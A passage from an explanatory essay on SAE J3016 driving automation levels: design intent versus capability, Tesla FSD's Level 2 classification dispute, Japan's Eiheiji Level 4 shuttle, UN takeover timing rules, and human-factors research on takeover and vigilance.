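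The manufacturer assigns a feature's level, based on what it knows from designing, developing and testing the feature. The level expresses the manufacturer's *design intent*, meaning the division of roles it designed the feature for. The committee concludes that no complete set of tests could identify or verify a feature's level.

The carmakers' consortium had a similar experience when it tried to develop objective tests. Its procedure began with a document in which the manufacturer described the system and stated its level, so the testers needed to know the level beforehand. The consortium drafted preliminary tests only for Level 2, and found the possibilities at Level 3 and above "virtually unlimited". A test can still show that a feature does its assigned job badly, but that result doesn't determine the feature's level.

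A single failure by the system or the person doesn't change the level. A Level 5 feature that comes to a road it can't handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, just as an inattentive driver is still the driver.

The committee's word "automatically" leaves some room to revise the assigned level. If a Level 5 feature repeatedly encountered roads it could not drive, its manufacturer would presumably have to acknowledge that the feature was Level 4.

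### One level per feature, and no fractions

The levels are mutually exclusive, so a feature cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4. The hardest case to classify is a Level 3 feature that can usually stop itself safely, for example by pulling onto a clear shoulder, but needs its user when there is no shoulder. SAE International rejects the labels "Level 3.5" and "partial Level 4" for such a feature, because a feature either performs the fallback whenever necessary or relies on a person at least some of the time.

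Labeling a feature "3.5" because it can stop itself 95% of the time would not change the user's role. She cannot know in advance whether the next failure will happen beside a clear shoulder, so she has to stay ready for every failure, as with any other Level 3 feature. The feature is still clearly different from one that can never stop itself, so the 95% figure is worth publishing too, but separately from the level.

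People use qualified levels anyway, as in the headline *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* (Shahan, 2026). Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, would rather define such a term than keep forbidding it. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2024), he proposes "Level 2+" for a Level 2 feature that can also turn at intersections or take an exit ramp. He wants legislators to regulate it together with Level 3, because drivers find it harder to stay attentive as the automation gets better.

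His concern about attention is reasonable, and the proposal might work well in a statute, but it would fit badly into SAE's scale. The driver of a "Level 2+" car has the same role as any other Level 2 driver, so the new category would depend on which manoeuvres the car can make.

### A prototype with a test driver

SAE International bases a test vehicle's level on the *production* design intent, meaning the roles planned for the finished product. A company developing a Level 4 driverless taxi usually starts with a trained person behind the wheel, who watches the road and intervenes when necessary. The prototype is already Level 4, even though that person does what a Level 2 driver does.

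Regulators who license testing by level need a rule like this. Without it, every driverless taxi would count as Level 2 until it ran without a test driver, and there would be no Level 4 testing to license. Authorities in China appear to follow the same logic. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen received a Level 3 permit in Hefei for a system it plans to have ready in 2027.

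However, under this rule, the level of a test vehicle's engaged feature doesn't give the actual role of the person in the driver's seat, as it does for every other car. The Level 4 definition makes the person in the prototype a passenger, but she might cause a crash if she behaved like one. A test vehicle therefore needs two descriptions, one of the roles in the finished product and one of the roles during the test. The same would be true of an AI agent that a company intends to run unattended but is still testing with an employee who checks every action.

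### Tesla's supervised software

The test-vehicle rule is at the centre of a long dispute about Tesla. The company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drives on city streets while the person in the driver's seat supervises. In 2020 Tesla began a pilot of a beta version with employees and a few customers. California requires permits for vehicles at Level 3 and above, so Tesla would need one if the beta was a Level 4 design under test rather than a Level 2 product.

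Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was Level 2. Guide Auto's *Tesla Admits Full Self-Driving is Just Level-2 Autonomy* quotes a letter that calls the FSD package "also representative of SAE L2". Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that in November 2020 the company listed things the beta could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones.

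A December 2020 letter quoted by The Deep Dive is more relevant because it concerns the finished product. Tesla wrote that it expected no changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, and that the final release would therefore still be Level 2.

According to California DMV (2021) notes from a call in March 2021, Tesla's staff said that the company was "firmly in L2" and that Elon Musk's public talk of Level 5 by the end of the year did not match engineering reality. They said the car would have to travel one or two million miles per driver interaction to reach a higher level. Tesla's pilot included 824 vehicles at the time, 71 of them with drivers who were not employees.

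This last remark treats the level as a measure of the car's reliability. A low rate of interventions might be an excellent reason to release the driver from supervising, but under SAE's definitions the level changes only when the manufacturer changes the driver's role.

The DMV also looked at performance. TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* reports that the department judged the beta to be Level 2 after demonstrations and advice from experts at UC Berkeley. In one demonstration, the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". That finding might be sound under California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle, but it doesn't settle the SAE level, because an unfinished Level 4 prototype could fail in the same way.

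Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, made the opposing case in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They compared SAE's definition of Level 4, phrase by phrase, with Tesla's own description of FSD. Tesla told customers, whom it called "beta testers", that it had designed the system for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It said unsupervised use would have to wait until the software was reliable enough and regulators had approved it. Widen and Koopman argued that this described a Level 4 design that was supervised only temporarily, while it was being tested.

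If Widen and Koopman are right, the beta was an unlicensed deployment. They argue that customers in their own cars were not the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees, the only people California allowed to test autonomous vehicles.

Some of Widen and Koopman's evidence is weaker than the rest. They could find no unambiguous statement from Tesla to the DMV that the beta was Level 2, but in a letter of April 2021 the department wrote that Tesla had "reiterated" that its city-streets feature was Level 2. The abstract of their longer paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, appeals to the beta's "capabilities", which by their own reading of J3016 do not determine its level. Tesla's letter of December 2020 also directly states its production intent. They reply that Tesla might never issue a final release, which is true but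 doesn't show what Tesla was designing.

Their best evidence is the sales description, because what Tesla told customers there about the finished product conflicts with what it told the regulator in that letter.

Tesla's instructions to drivers cannot resolve the conflict, because they suit a Level 2 customer and someone testing a Level 4 prototype equally well. Tesla told beta users to pay constant attention and be ready to act immediately. Stanford CIS (2021) points out that California law gives the test driver of an autonomous vehicle a similar role.

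The level depends on whether the beta was a separate product or an early version of a different one. A version that needed no supervision would be a new feature, even if it shared most of its code with the old one. A company can sell a Level 2 feature while it develops a Level 4 one. But if customers' drives are also used to test the Level 4 feature, it is hard to say which feature the customers are using, and SAE International offers no rule for deciding.

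### The position in 2026

Tesla now openly calls its robotaxi service Level 4. The service began carrying members of the public in Austin in June 2025, with employees in the front passenger seat to intervene if necessary (PropertyCasualty360, *the latest on autonomous vehicles*, 2025). A Texas law that took effect on 28 May 2026 requires commercial operators to have state authorization, and Tesla certified its own software as Level 4 (Tesla North, *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous*, 2026). According to the Miami Herald, the filing covered 42 Model Ys, a model that Tesla also sells to the public.

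In September Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). That certification is separate from the car's SAE level.

The version for private owners, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still Level 2. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the driver remains responsible at all times, however much of the driving the software does. Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading.

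A Model Y can therefore be Level 4 as a taxi and Level 2 in a private driveway, as one would expect if levels belong to features. The robotaxi service proves that Tesla was working toward a Level 4 design, but not that the 2021 beta was that design. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that Tesla plans to offer unsupervised driving to owners only by adding their cars to its robotaxi fleet, within a limited area. That would be a separate feature with its own operational design domain. This separation makes the Level 2 label for the supervised version easier to defend than it was in 2021, when Tesla presented supervision as a temporary stage of the same product.

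### Can a manufacturer choose its own label?

If the level depends on design intent, and only the manufacturer knows that intent, the manufacturer seems free to pick whichever level suits it. Tesla's critics say it chose its level this way to avoid California's permits.

SAE International treats a level as a statement to users about their role. A manufacturer that assigns Level 3 tells users they may stop watching the road but must respond to an alert, and it then has to build a feature for which that is true. The committee also says that the roles follow from both the design and the instructions to the user, so a manufacturer cannot consistently call a feature Level 2 and tell drivers they may read while using it.

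This answer works well against a manufacturer that picks too high a level, because its customers will stop watching the road and the feature's failures will be hard to hide. It works much less well against one that picks too low a level. Calling a nearly driverless car Level 2 has few drawbacks for the manufacturer, leaves the customer to supervise and may avoid the need for a permit. The statement to users is also true, because they do have to supervise.

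J3016 has no procedure for challenging such a label. As a voluntary convention it probably doesn't need one, but a regulator that ties permits to the levels does. The regulator can't measure intent on a test track, but it can compare the manufacturer's letters with its owner's manuals, advertisements and development plans. Widen and Koopman made a similar comparison using only Tesla's public statements and released correspondence, and a regulator could also demand internal documents.

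## Keeping capability apart from role

Because a level depends only on who does what, a simple system can have a higher level than a sophisticated one. SAE International gives the example of people movers and airport shuttles, which have operated at Level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed route behind barriers that keep other traffic out, and nobody has to watch them or take over. A Level 3 feature for open roads is much harder to build because it has to cope with mixed traffic and bad weather, which the committee calls "a significantly higher technological bar".

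### A Level 4 shuttle that could not cross an intersection

In May 2023 the town of Eiheiji in central Japan began the country's first Level 4 passenger service. Arab News' *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024) describes a seven-seat vehicle that travelled 2 kilometres along a walkway in about ten minutes, at no more than 12 km/h, and ran only on weekends and public holidays. A year after the launch, Level 4 vehicles in Japan still could not cross intersections, for technical and legal reasons.

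The shuttle uses sensors and radar to avoid obstacles, according to The Star's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* (2023). On 29 October 2023 it hit a parked bicycle. The Japan Times (2023) reports that it struck the pedal at about 4 km/h, detected the contact and made an emergency stop. None of the four passengers was hurt. The camera had not recognised the bicycle, and the service stayed suspended until March 2024 while the operator improved the vehicles' visual recognition.

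One collision is too few to estimate a crash rate, and the shuttle had not travelled far. It had carried 1,348 people by April 2024, so even if each had ridden alone, in both directions, it would have covered less than 5,400 km with passengers aboard. Still, almost any human driver moving at walking pace would have seen the bicycle. The shuttle was Level 4 because its design didn't require a person to watch for bicycles.

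Newer shuttles also work in confined areas. Borrás (2026) reports in *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* that the airport has put two automated electric buses into service on its own grounds with no human monitor.

### A Level 2 system for city streets

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can do far more than the Eiheiji shuttle. It turns at intersections, responds to traffic lights, negotiates roundabouts, merges onto highways and steers around obstacles. In *Article 39*, a filing seeking European approval for FSD, Tesla writes that the Level 2 classification reflects FSD's design intent and "not the system's technological capability". This is a fair reading of the standard, whatever Tesla's reasons for choosing the label.

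It is harder to say how good the system is. Electrek reports Tesla's 2026 headline figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. A collision is "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. The eightfold difference is a poor measure of FSD's safety because Tesla based the American average on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which often happens without an airbag deploying, and because the average American car is more than 12 years old.

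Tesla's manually driven cars are a better baseline, and Tesla calls this the most direct comparison. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), manually driven Teslas with active safety features had a major collision about every 2.2 million miles, which reduces the advantage from eight times to about 2.4 times.

The European filing also separates the results by type of road. These are the rates for North America from January to October 2025:

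| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access road | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

The type of road matters because highways have the fewest collisions per mile, and they accounted for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles. When all roads are pooled, FSD's collision rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. If manual drivers had driven FSD's mix of roads and kept their own collision rate on each type, the difference would be 49%.

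Even on the same type of road, drivers may switch FSD on when conditions are easier. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which leaves some of the harder miles to the human driver.

Some crashes may also be missing from Tesla's count. Tesla includes a crash if FSD was on at any point in the preceding five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators point out that Tesla may receive no data if a crash destroys the car's communications.

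NHTSA's crash reports cannot fill the gap, because manufacturers do not have to report mileage. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead believes crashes grew faster than mileage, but the counts alone are not enough to establish this. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, write that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes.

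Koopman concluded that readers could learn nothing useful about FSD's safety from Tesla's November 2025 report. The European filing is somewhat better evidence because it separates four types of road. It suggests that a Tesla with both FSD and a supervising driver may well crash less often than one without FSD.

But even perfectly accurate crash figures would not show how well the software drives, because a person is there to catch its mistakes. Suppose that drivers catch 99 of every 100 mistakes that would otherwise cause a major collision. One collision per 5 million miles would then mean one such mistake every 50,000 miles. If drivers catch only 90 of every 100, the same crash record would mean one mistake every 500,000 miles. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how often drivers prevented a crash. Counting how often they turn the system off would not be enough, since they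 may do so out of impatience.

### Two axes behind one number

A grid can separate the two things that the single scale combines, with the person's role down the side and the difficulty of the conditions across the top:

| Person's role | Easier conditions | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Parking with a key fob (Level 2) | Tesla's FSD (Level 2) |
| Fallback-ready user | Motorway traffic-jam feature (Level 3) | SAE's example of open roads in bad weather (Level 3) |
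| Passenger | Eiheiji shuttle, airport people mover (Level 4) | Driverless taxi in a city (Level 4) |

Each row gives the person a different role, and within a row the system's job gets harder from left to right. For these examples, the level number identifies the row but not the column. Only Level 5 specifies both, since it combines the passenger's role with unlimited conditions.

The columns are a simplification, because it is unclear whether a slow route through a crowd is easier than an empty motorway at night.

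Neither axis measures capability. Two driverless taxi services in the same city could both operate at Level 4 even if one crashed five times as often as the other.

The axes are independent in that any role can be combined with any conditions, but some combinations are harder to build than others. In the same city, an unsupervised system must be able to do things that a supervised one can leave to its driver.

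### The least a system must be able to do

A role therefore depends on capability to some extent. SAE International says its summary table gives "minimum rather than maximum capabilities for each level", and these minimums rise with the level. A Level 2 feature need only control steering and speed together. A Level 3 feature must also do the rest of the driving and detect its own limits in time to alert the user. A Level 4 feature must also be able to perform the fallback whenever needed.

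The hardest task for a Level 3 feature may be recognising its own limits. On the blog that carries *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman calls this part of the most difficult problem in autonomous vehicle design, because machine learning performs badly in situations that were not covered in training.

The capability floor for Level 4 depends on the domain. At a given rate of braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, a shuttle travelling at 12 km/h stops in just under 3 metres, while a car at 108 km/h needs 225 metres. The shuttle can also stop almost anywhere on a footpath without endangering anyone, but a car that stops in a motorway lane might be hit from behind. A designer may therefore be able to meet the floor on a footpath but not on a motorway.

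One sentence in the standard also seems to set an upper limit on capability. SAE International writes that a Level 2 feature is "capable of only limited" detection and response, so there are some events it cannot recognise or handle. Taken literally, this would exclude from Level 2 any feature that can handle every event, which would make the level depend on capability. That reading conflicts with the committee's statements that the table gives minimums and that levels express design intent. The sentence makes more sense as an explanation of why the driver has to supervise, but the next edition could reword it to make this clearer.

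A second difficulty is that the committee does not say how reliable a Level 4 fallback must be. "Whenever needed" can't mean that the system never fails, because SAE International describes rare events that completely disable a Level 4 system, such as the loss of both main and backup power.

A malfunction is different from a gap that the designer knows about. A highway feature that relies on its user in tunnels has a known gap, like the feature that needs its user when there is no shoulder, so it is Level 3. The designer could make it Level 4 by excluding tunnels from its domain, as long as the car can always stop before entering one.

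Missing the bicycle at Eiheiji was a single failure, so the shuttle stayed at Level 4. If the camera had regularly missed bicycles, the shuttle could not have performed the driving task on that path. The operator would have had to improve the camera system, keep bicycles away or put a supervisor on board.

### One intervention every 10,000 miles

Two hypothetical systems show how far the floor can be from overall skill. The first is a Level 2 car that drives almost anywhere and needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles. The second is a Level 4 shuttle that circles a one-mile loop at walking pace. About once every ten miles, it stops unnecessarily for a shadow or a plastic bag, but it always stops safely by itself, and an employee restarts it later.

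The shuttle fails a thousand times as often as the car. A commuter who drives the car 10,000 miles a year would have to intervene about once a year, but she would have to supervise every mile because she could not know when she would be needed. If nobody supervised and one in ten missed interventions led to a major collision, the car would have a major collision every 100,000 miles. That is more than six times Tesla's estimate of the rate for the average American driver. To match that driver, no more than one in 66 missed interventions could lead to a major collision.

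The shuttle's passengers can sleep. When the shuttle fails, it stops on a quiet loop, and the worst likely result is a delay.

The car could move to a higher level even if it fails just as often. Suppose it still meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, but now always detects the problem in time, alerts the commuter and keeps driving safely until she takes over. Its maker could then redesign it as a Level 3 feature and let her read. If it could also bring itself to a safe stop every time, it could be Level 4. Similarly, a skilled AI agent that rarely makes mistakes but can't detect them needs a supervisor, while a much simpler one may not need one if it reliably undoes its work whenever a check fails.

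The failure rate matters too. If the car needed help only once in 100 million miles, its maker might reasonably treat the remaining failures as malfunctions and stop requiring the driver to supervise. The standard doesn't specify how rare failures must be for this, so the maker or a regulator has to decide what risk is acceptable.

The invented shuttle needs an employee to get it moving again, and some real Level 4 services also depend on people to complete trips. Motorhead found five reports of crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Motorhead accepts that using remote operators this way does not disqualify the service from Level 4.

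SAE International's text allows a remote driver to take over from a Level 4 system, but the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without one. Wendling's example of the double-parked car seems to conflict with this, since she assigned Level 3 to a vehicle designed for a remote person to drive it around the obstacle. Whether Tesla's robotaxis meet the Level 4 requirement depends on what would have happened if no operator had answered. If the car could have waited safely where it was, the operator was needed only to finish the trip. If it had stopped on a railway crossing and the design relied on the operator to move it, it would not have met the requirement.

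## Stating the human's duty: supervising or being ready to respond

People in these roles need to know what their duties are before anything goes wrong. A driver using a Level 2 feature must *supervise* it. The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 feature must be *receptive*, meaning able to notice and respond to an alert or an obvious failure.

SAE International defines supervision as monitoring how the feature performs, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing whatever else the driving task requires. In its example, a driver brakes after noticing that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve. She notices without an alert because she was already watching for mistakes.

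The committee compares receptivity to hearing a fire alarm. People notice an alarm or a ringing telephone without having watched it. The commuter reading her email in the traffic jam can likewise notice the car's request to take over without watching for it.

### What each person has to do

The committee considers the word "monitor" too vague to state a duty, so it distinguishes four things to monitor: the road, the automation, the rest of the vehicle and the user. The driver monitors the road and the automation at Level 2, while the system monitors both at Level 3. A driver who is monitoring the road can still glance away, as drivers of ordinary cars do to read a sign or tune the radio.

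| | Level 2 driver | Level 3 fallback-ready user |
|---|---|---|
| Before switching on | Decides whether using the feature is appropriate | Checks that the vehicle is fit to operate and decides whether to engage the feature |
| While it is on | Watches the road, supervises the feature and corrects it | Stays receptive to requests and evident failures |
| When to take over | Immediately, whenever necessary, with or without an alert | In good time after a request or an evident vehicle failure |
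| After taking over | Drives on, or stops the car if necessary | Decides whether to drive on or stop, and how |

The Level 3 user must also respond to failures that trigger no request to intervene, but only if they are evident. A burst front tyre is evident because she feels the car pull to one side. The committee does not expect her to notice if the glass falls out of the left mirror on a free-flowing highway, because the loss isn't apparent and doesn't affect how the system drives.

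Some faults fall between these two. For example, a sticking brake can pull a car gently to the left whenever it slows down. SAE International describes a Level 2 driver who sees the drift and corrects it, and a Level 4 system that detects the drift and stops the car, but gives no Level 3 example. A Level 3 system that steered smoothly against the pull might hide the fault from a user who was reading, and SAE International does not require a Level 3 system to monitor the rest of the vehicle.

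### What receptivity requires of the system

The user can stop watching only if the system detects its own limits and failures, issues a timely request to intervene, and then keeps driving for "at least several seconds".

Continuing to drive is demanding because the system may have just lost a component when it issues the request. In one of the committee's examples, a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It alerts the user, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. The designer therefore has to give the system another way to sense the road during those seconds.

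ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) sorts a system's limits by how much warning they allow. A motorway exit is a long-term limit that the system can announce well in advance. A construction site that the system cannot handle is a mid-term limit, which leaves the person some time to take over. ISO considers mid-term limits central to Level 3. Short-term limits require an immediate response and are typical of Level 2.

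ISO also describes *silent failures*, which the system neither detects nor reports. At Level 2 the driver may catch one by noticing the car behaving oddly. At Level 3 there may be nobody watching, so a silent failure is much more dangerous, even if it happens less often.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), "several seconds" could mean 90 metres of travel if it is three seconds, or 300 metres if it is ten. To give the user ten seconds to take over before the car reaches an obstacle, the system has to recognise the obstacle at least 300 metres away. The system must handle anything that appears closer by itself, usually by braking.

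### The UN's timing rules

Regulators have had to replace "several seconds" with figures. Two UN regulations cover the two duties. Governments negotiate both through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and participating countries use them to approve new vehicle types. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h and would normally be Level 3. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to driver control assistance systems, which it places at Level 2.

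Regulation 157 calls the request to intervene a *transition demand*. The car must intensify it within four seconds, adding a vibration or a similar physical signal if the car is moving. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it may not begin stopping until ten seconds after the demand started, except after a severe failure. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 412 metres if it holds that speed for ten seconds and then brakes to a stop at the normal maximum of 4 metres per second squared.

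When the driver grabs the wheel in response to the demand, the car must confirm that she is attentive before the system switches off, for example by detecting that she is looking at the road ahead or at the mirrors. Once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. For the commuter at minute 50, the car therefore always returns to manual driving, but she might not know this, like the drivers in Gothenburg who expected Level 2.

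The United Nations also requires the car to check that the driver is available. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car must issue a transition demand. It must also look for signs that she is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn her. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

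A driver who fell asleep could therefore travel for 45 seconds before the car issued a takeover request, and for at least another ten before it began to stop, although a manufacturer may make its system react sooner. At 30 metres per second, the car would cover 1,650 metres in those 55 seconds. The system drives and monitors the road throughout, so the danger is that she might have to take over during that time.

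At Level 2 the car needs its driver all the time, so UNECE sets much shorter limits. These are the latest times allowed in the original text for a driver who looks away from the road and doesn't look back, at speeds above 10 km/h:

| Seconds after looking away | What the car must do | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tell her to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 | Intensify the warning, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
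| 13 | Tell her to take direct control | 390 m |
| 18 | Begin an automatic stop | 540 m |

Even five seconds is a long time for nobody to be fully watching the road. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues. The study found that glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Its drivers had no Level 2 system to hold the lane, so the same glance might be less risky with one, but the driver could still miss a hazard that the system cannot recognise.

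The original text also requires a reminder when the driver takes her hands off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if her eyes are on the road. Later amendments have relaxed this rule. The first series, since adopted, lets some systems omit the hands-on reminder and start manoeuvres themselves, according to *UN R171* (2024), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The site's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a second series. An April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads, which a related entry on the site defines as divided roads that have no intersections but still allow pedestrians and cyclists.

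According to a GlobalAutoRegs record, Norway's representative objected during the negotiations that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. Neither feature changes the systems' level, because the driver must still watch the road, so Norway was presumably worried that drivers would stop watching.

Regulation 157 has changed less. The supplement that GlobalAutoRegs lists as adopted in June 2025 deals with lane changes and terminology. The UN has adopted separate regulations on systems that warn of driver distraction and drowsiness.

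### Can people take over in time?

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. People took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels about 82 metres. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing a visual task.

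A safe rule has to work for slow drivers as well as average ones, so an average of 2.72 seconds doesn't show that the UN's ten seconds is generous. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving when nothing urgent was happening. The participants took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of the slowest would presumably have hurried in an emergency, so the upper figure probably overstates how long people need, but the range shows how much they vary.

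These times also measure when a person starts to act, which may be before she understands the traffic around her. A driver can take the wheel in two seconds and steer into a car she hasn't seen. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) therefore examined the quality of takeovers as well as their timing, using 51 experiments from 48 articles. Takeovers were worse when drivers had been doing other tasks, especially tasks that used the same senses or limbs as driving. There was only weak evidence that giving drivers less time to take over did harm, and giving them extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference.

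Participants in these experiments usually know that a takeover is coming, and most drive for about an hour or less. Someone who has received only two takeover requests in a year may respond quite differently. On balance, the research indicates that most alert people can take over within ten seconds, but it provides much less evidence about how many will be alert after months of use.

### Can people keep supervising?

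The evidence on supervision is less encouraging. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Later researchers called this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this result to automated factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to make sure the automation is working. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators' manual skills also fade with disuse, although they need those skills most when the automation fails.

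Bainbridge considered the obvious remedy, an alarm that calls the operator when something goes wrong, but asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Level 3 replaces supervision with an alarm in much the same way, so a driver may not know to take over if the alarm fails.

A motorway is more eventful than Mackworth's dial, so his results may not transfer directly, and field studies are better evidence. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) filmed 20 volunteers who each drove a car with driver assistance for a month. Ten had only adaptive cruise control, and the other ten also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. By the end of the month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

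Ten drivers of one model are a small sample, and a driver with her hands in her lap may still be watching the road. *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) measured where drivers looked on 290 occasions when they switched off Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in their own cars. They looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, when they were driving manually. Autopilot may not have caused the whole difference, because drivers may have chosen to use it where the road needed less attention. Still, both studies suggest that many people supervise less than the role requires.

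### Should anyone assign a role that people cannot sustain?

It seems wrong to build a car that depends on people doing a job they are bad at, and ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) makes this objection to the new Level 2 rules. It shares Koopman's concern that better automation makes drivers less attentive, and adds that they then have to intervene "in a split second" while remaining fully legally responsible. UNECE gives the same warning about attention in its own regulation.

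SAE International could fairly defend its definitions by saying that it only describes roles and leaves manufacturers to assign them. But a manufacturer that knows how drivers behave cannot use the definitions to excuse its design.

One remedy is to monitor the driver. SAE International considers this most useful at Levels 2 and 3, where misuse is a problem and the system still depends on a person. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at her phone, but ETSC and UNECE both acknowledge that it cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Monitoring is therefore worth doing because it enforces the visible part of the duty, but it may not fix the vigilance decrement. The same limit would apply to software that checks whether a person overseeing an AI agent has the right window open.

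Longer handovers would help a Level 3 user but not a Level 2 driver, who may get no warning. They would also require a more capable system. To give the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment 26 seconds at 30 metres per second, a car would need to detect the problem from 780 metres away, well beyond the range of most car sensors. After an internal failure, it would have to keep driving safely for the full 26 seconds. A system that could always do this could often use the time to find a safe place to stop, so it would almost not need the user.

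This is one reason that some companies skip Level 3. In *SAE J3016*, MacRae's (2023) collection of analysts' opinions, Jeremy Carlson of the market research firm S&P Global Mobility writes that human-factors research suggests no handover time is reasonable. He adds that Waymo and Cruise dropped the idea early to build cars with no driver. The takeover studies don't support so strong a claim, since most participants responded within a few seconds. His argument is stronger if "reasonable" means reliable enough for millions of handovers in heavy traffic.

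Carmakers can also skip Level 3 by staying at Level 2. Carlson forecast that by the end of the decade they would sell about 15 times as many advanced Level 2 systems as Level 3 ones. Staying at Level 2 avoids the handover but keeps the driver supervising a system that rarely needs her, the job Bainbridge thought people were worst at. Only a move to Level 4 removes both duties. That move may become easier in many countries from January 2027, when the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles take effect, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

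The evidence gives more reason to worry about long periods of Level 2 supervision than about Level 3 handovers in slow traffic. A car using a traffic-jam feature at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in ten seconds, and stopping in its lane is less dangerous when the surrounding cars are also moving slowly. At 130 km/h it would travel 361 metres in the same time, and a stationary car would be a serious hazard.

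### What may a Level 3 user do in the meantime?

Tawhid Khan, another analyst in MacRae's collection, complains that J3016 does not specify what a person may do while a Level 3 feature is driving, how to measure the attention she must keep, or how to test whether a handover succeeded. He is right that these are missing. SAE International specifies the state she must be in and leaves others to decide which activities are allowed.

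This avoids a list of permitted activities, which would soon be out of date and would ignore that the same activity can leave one person receptive and another oblivious. But "be receptive" is hard advice for a user to follow when she is deciding what to do with her hands and eyes, because she may not know whether she would notice an alert while absorbed in a film.

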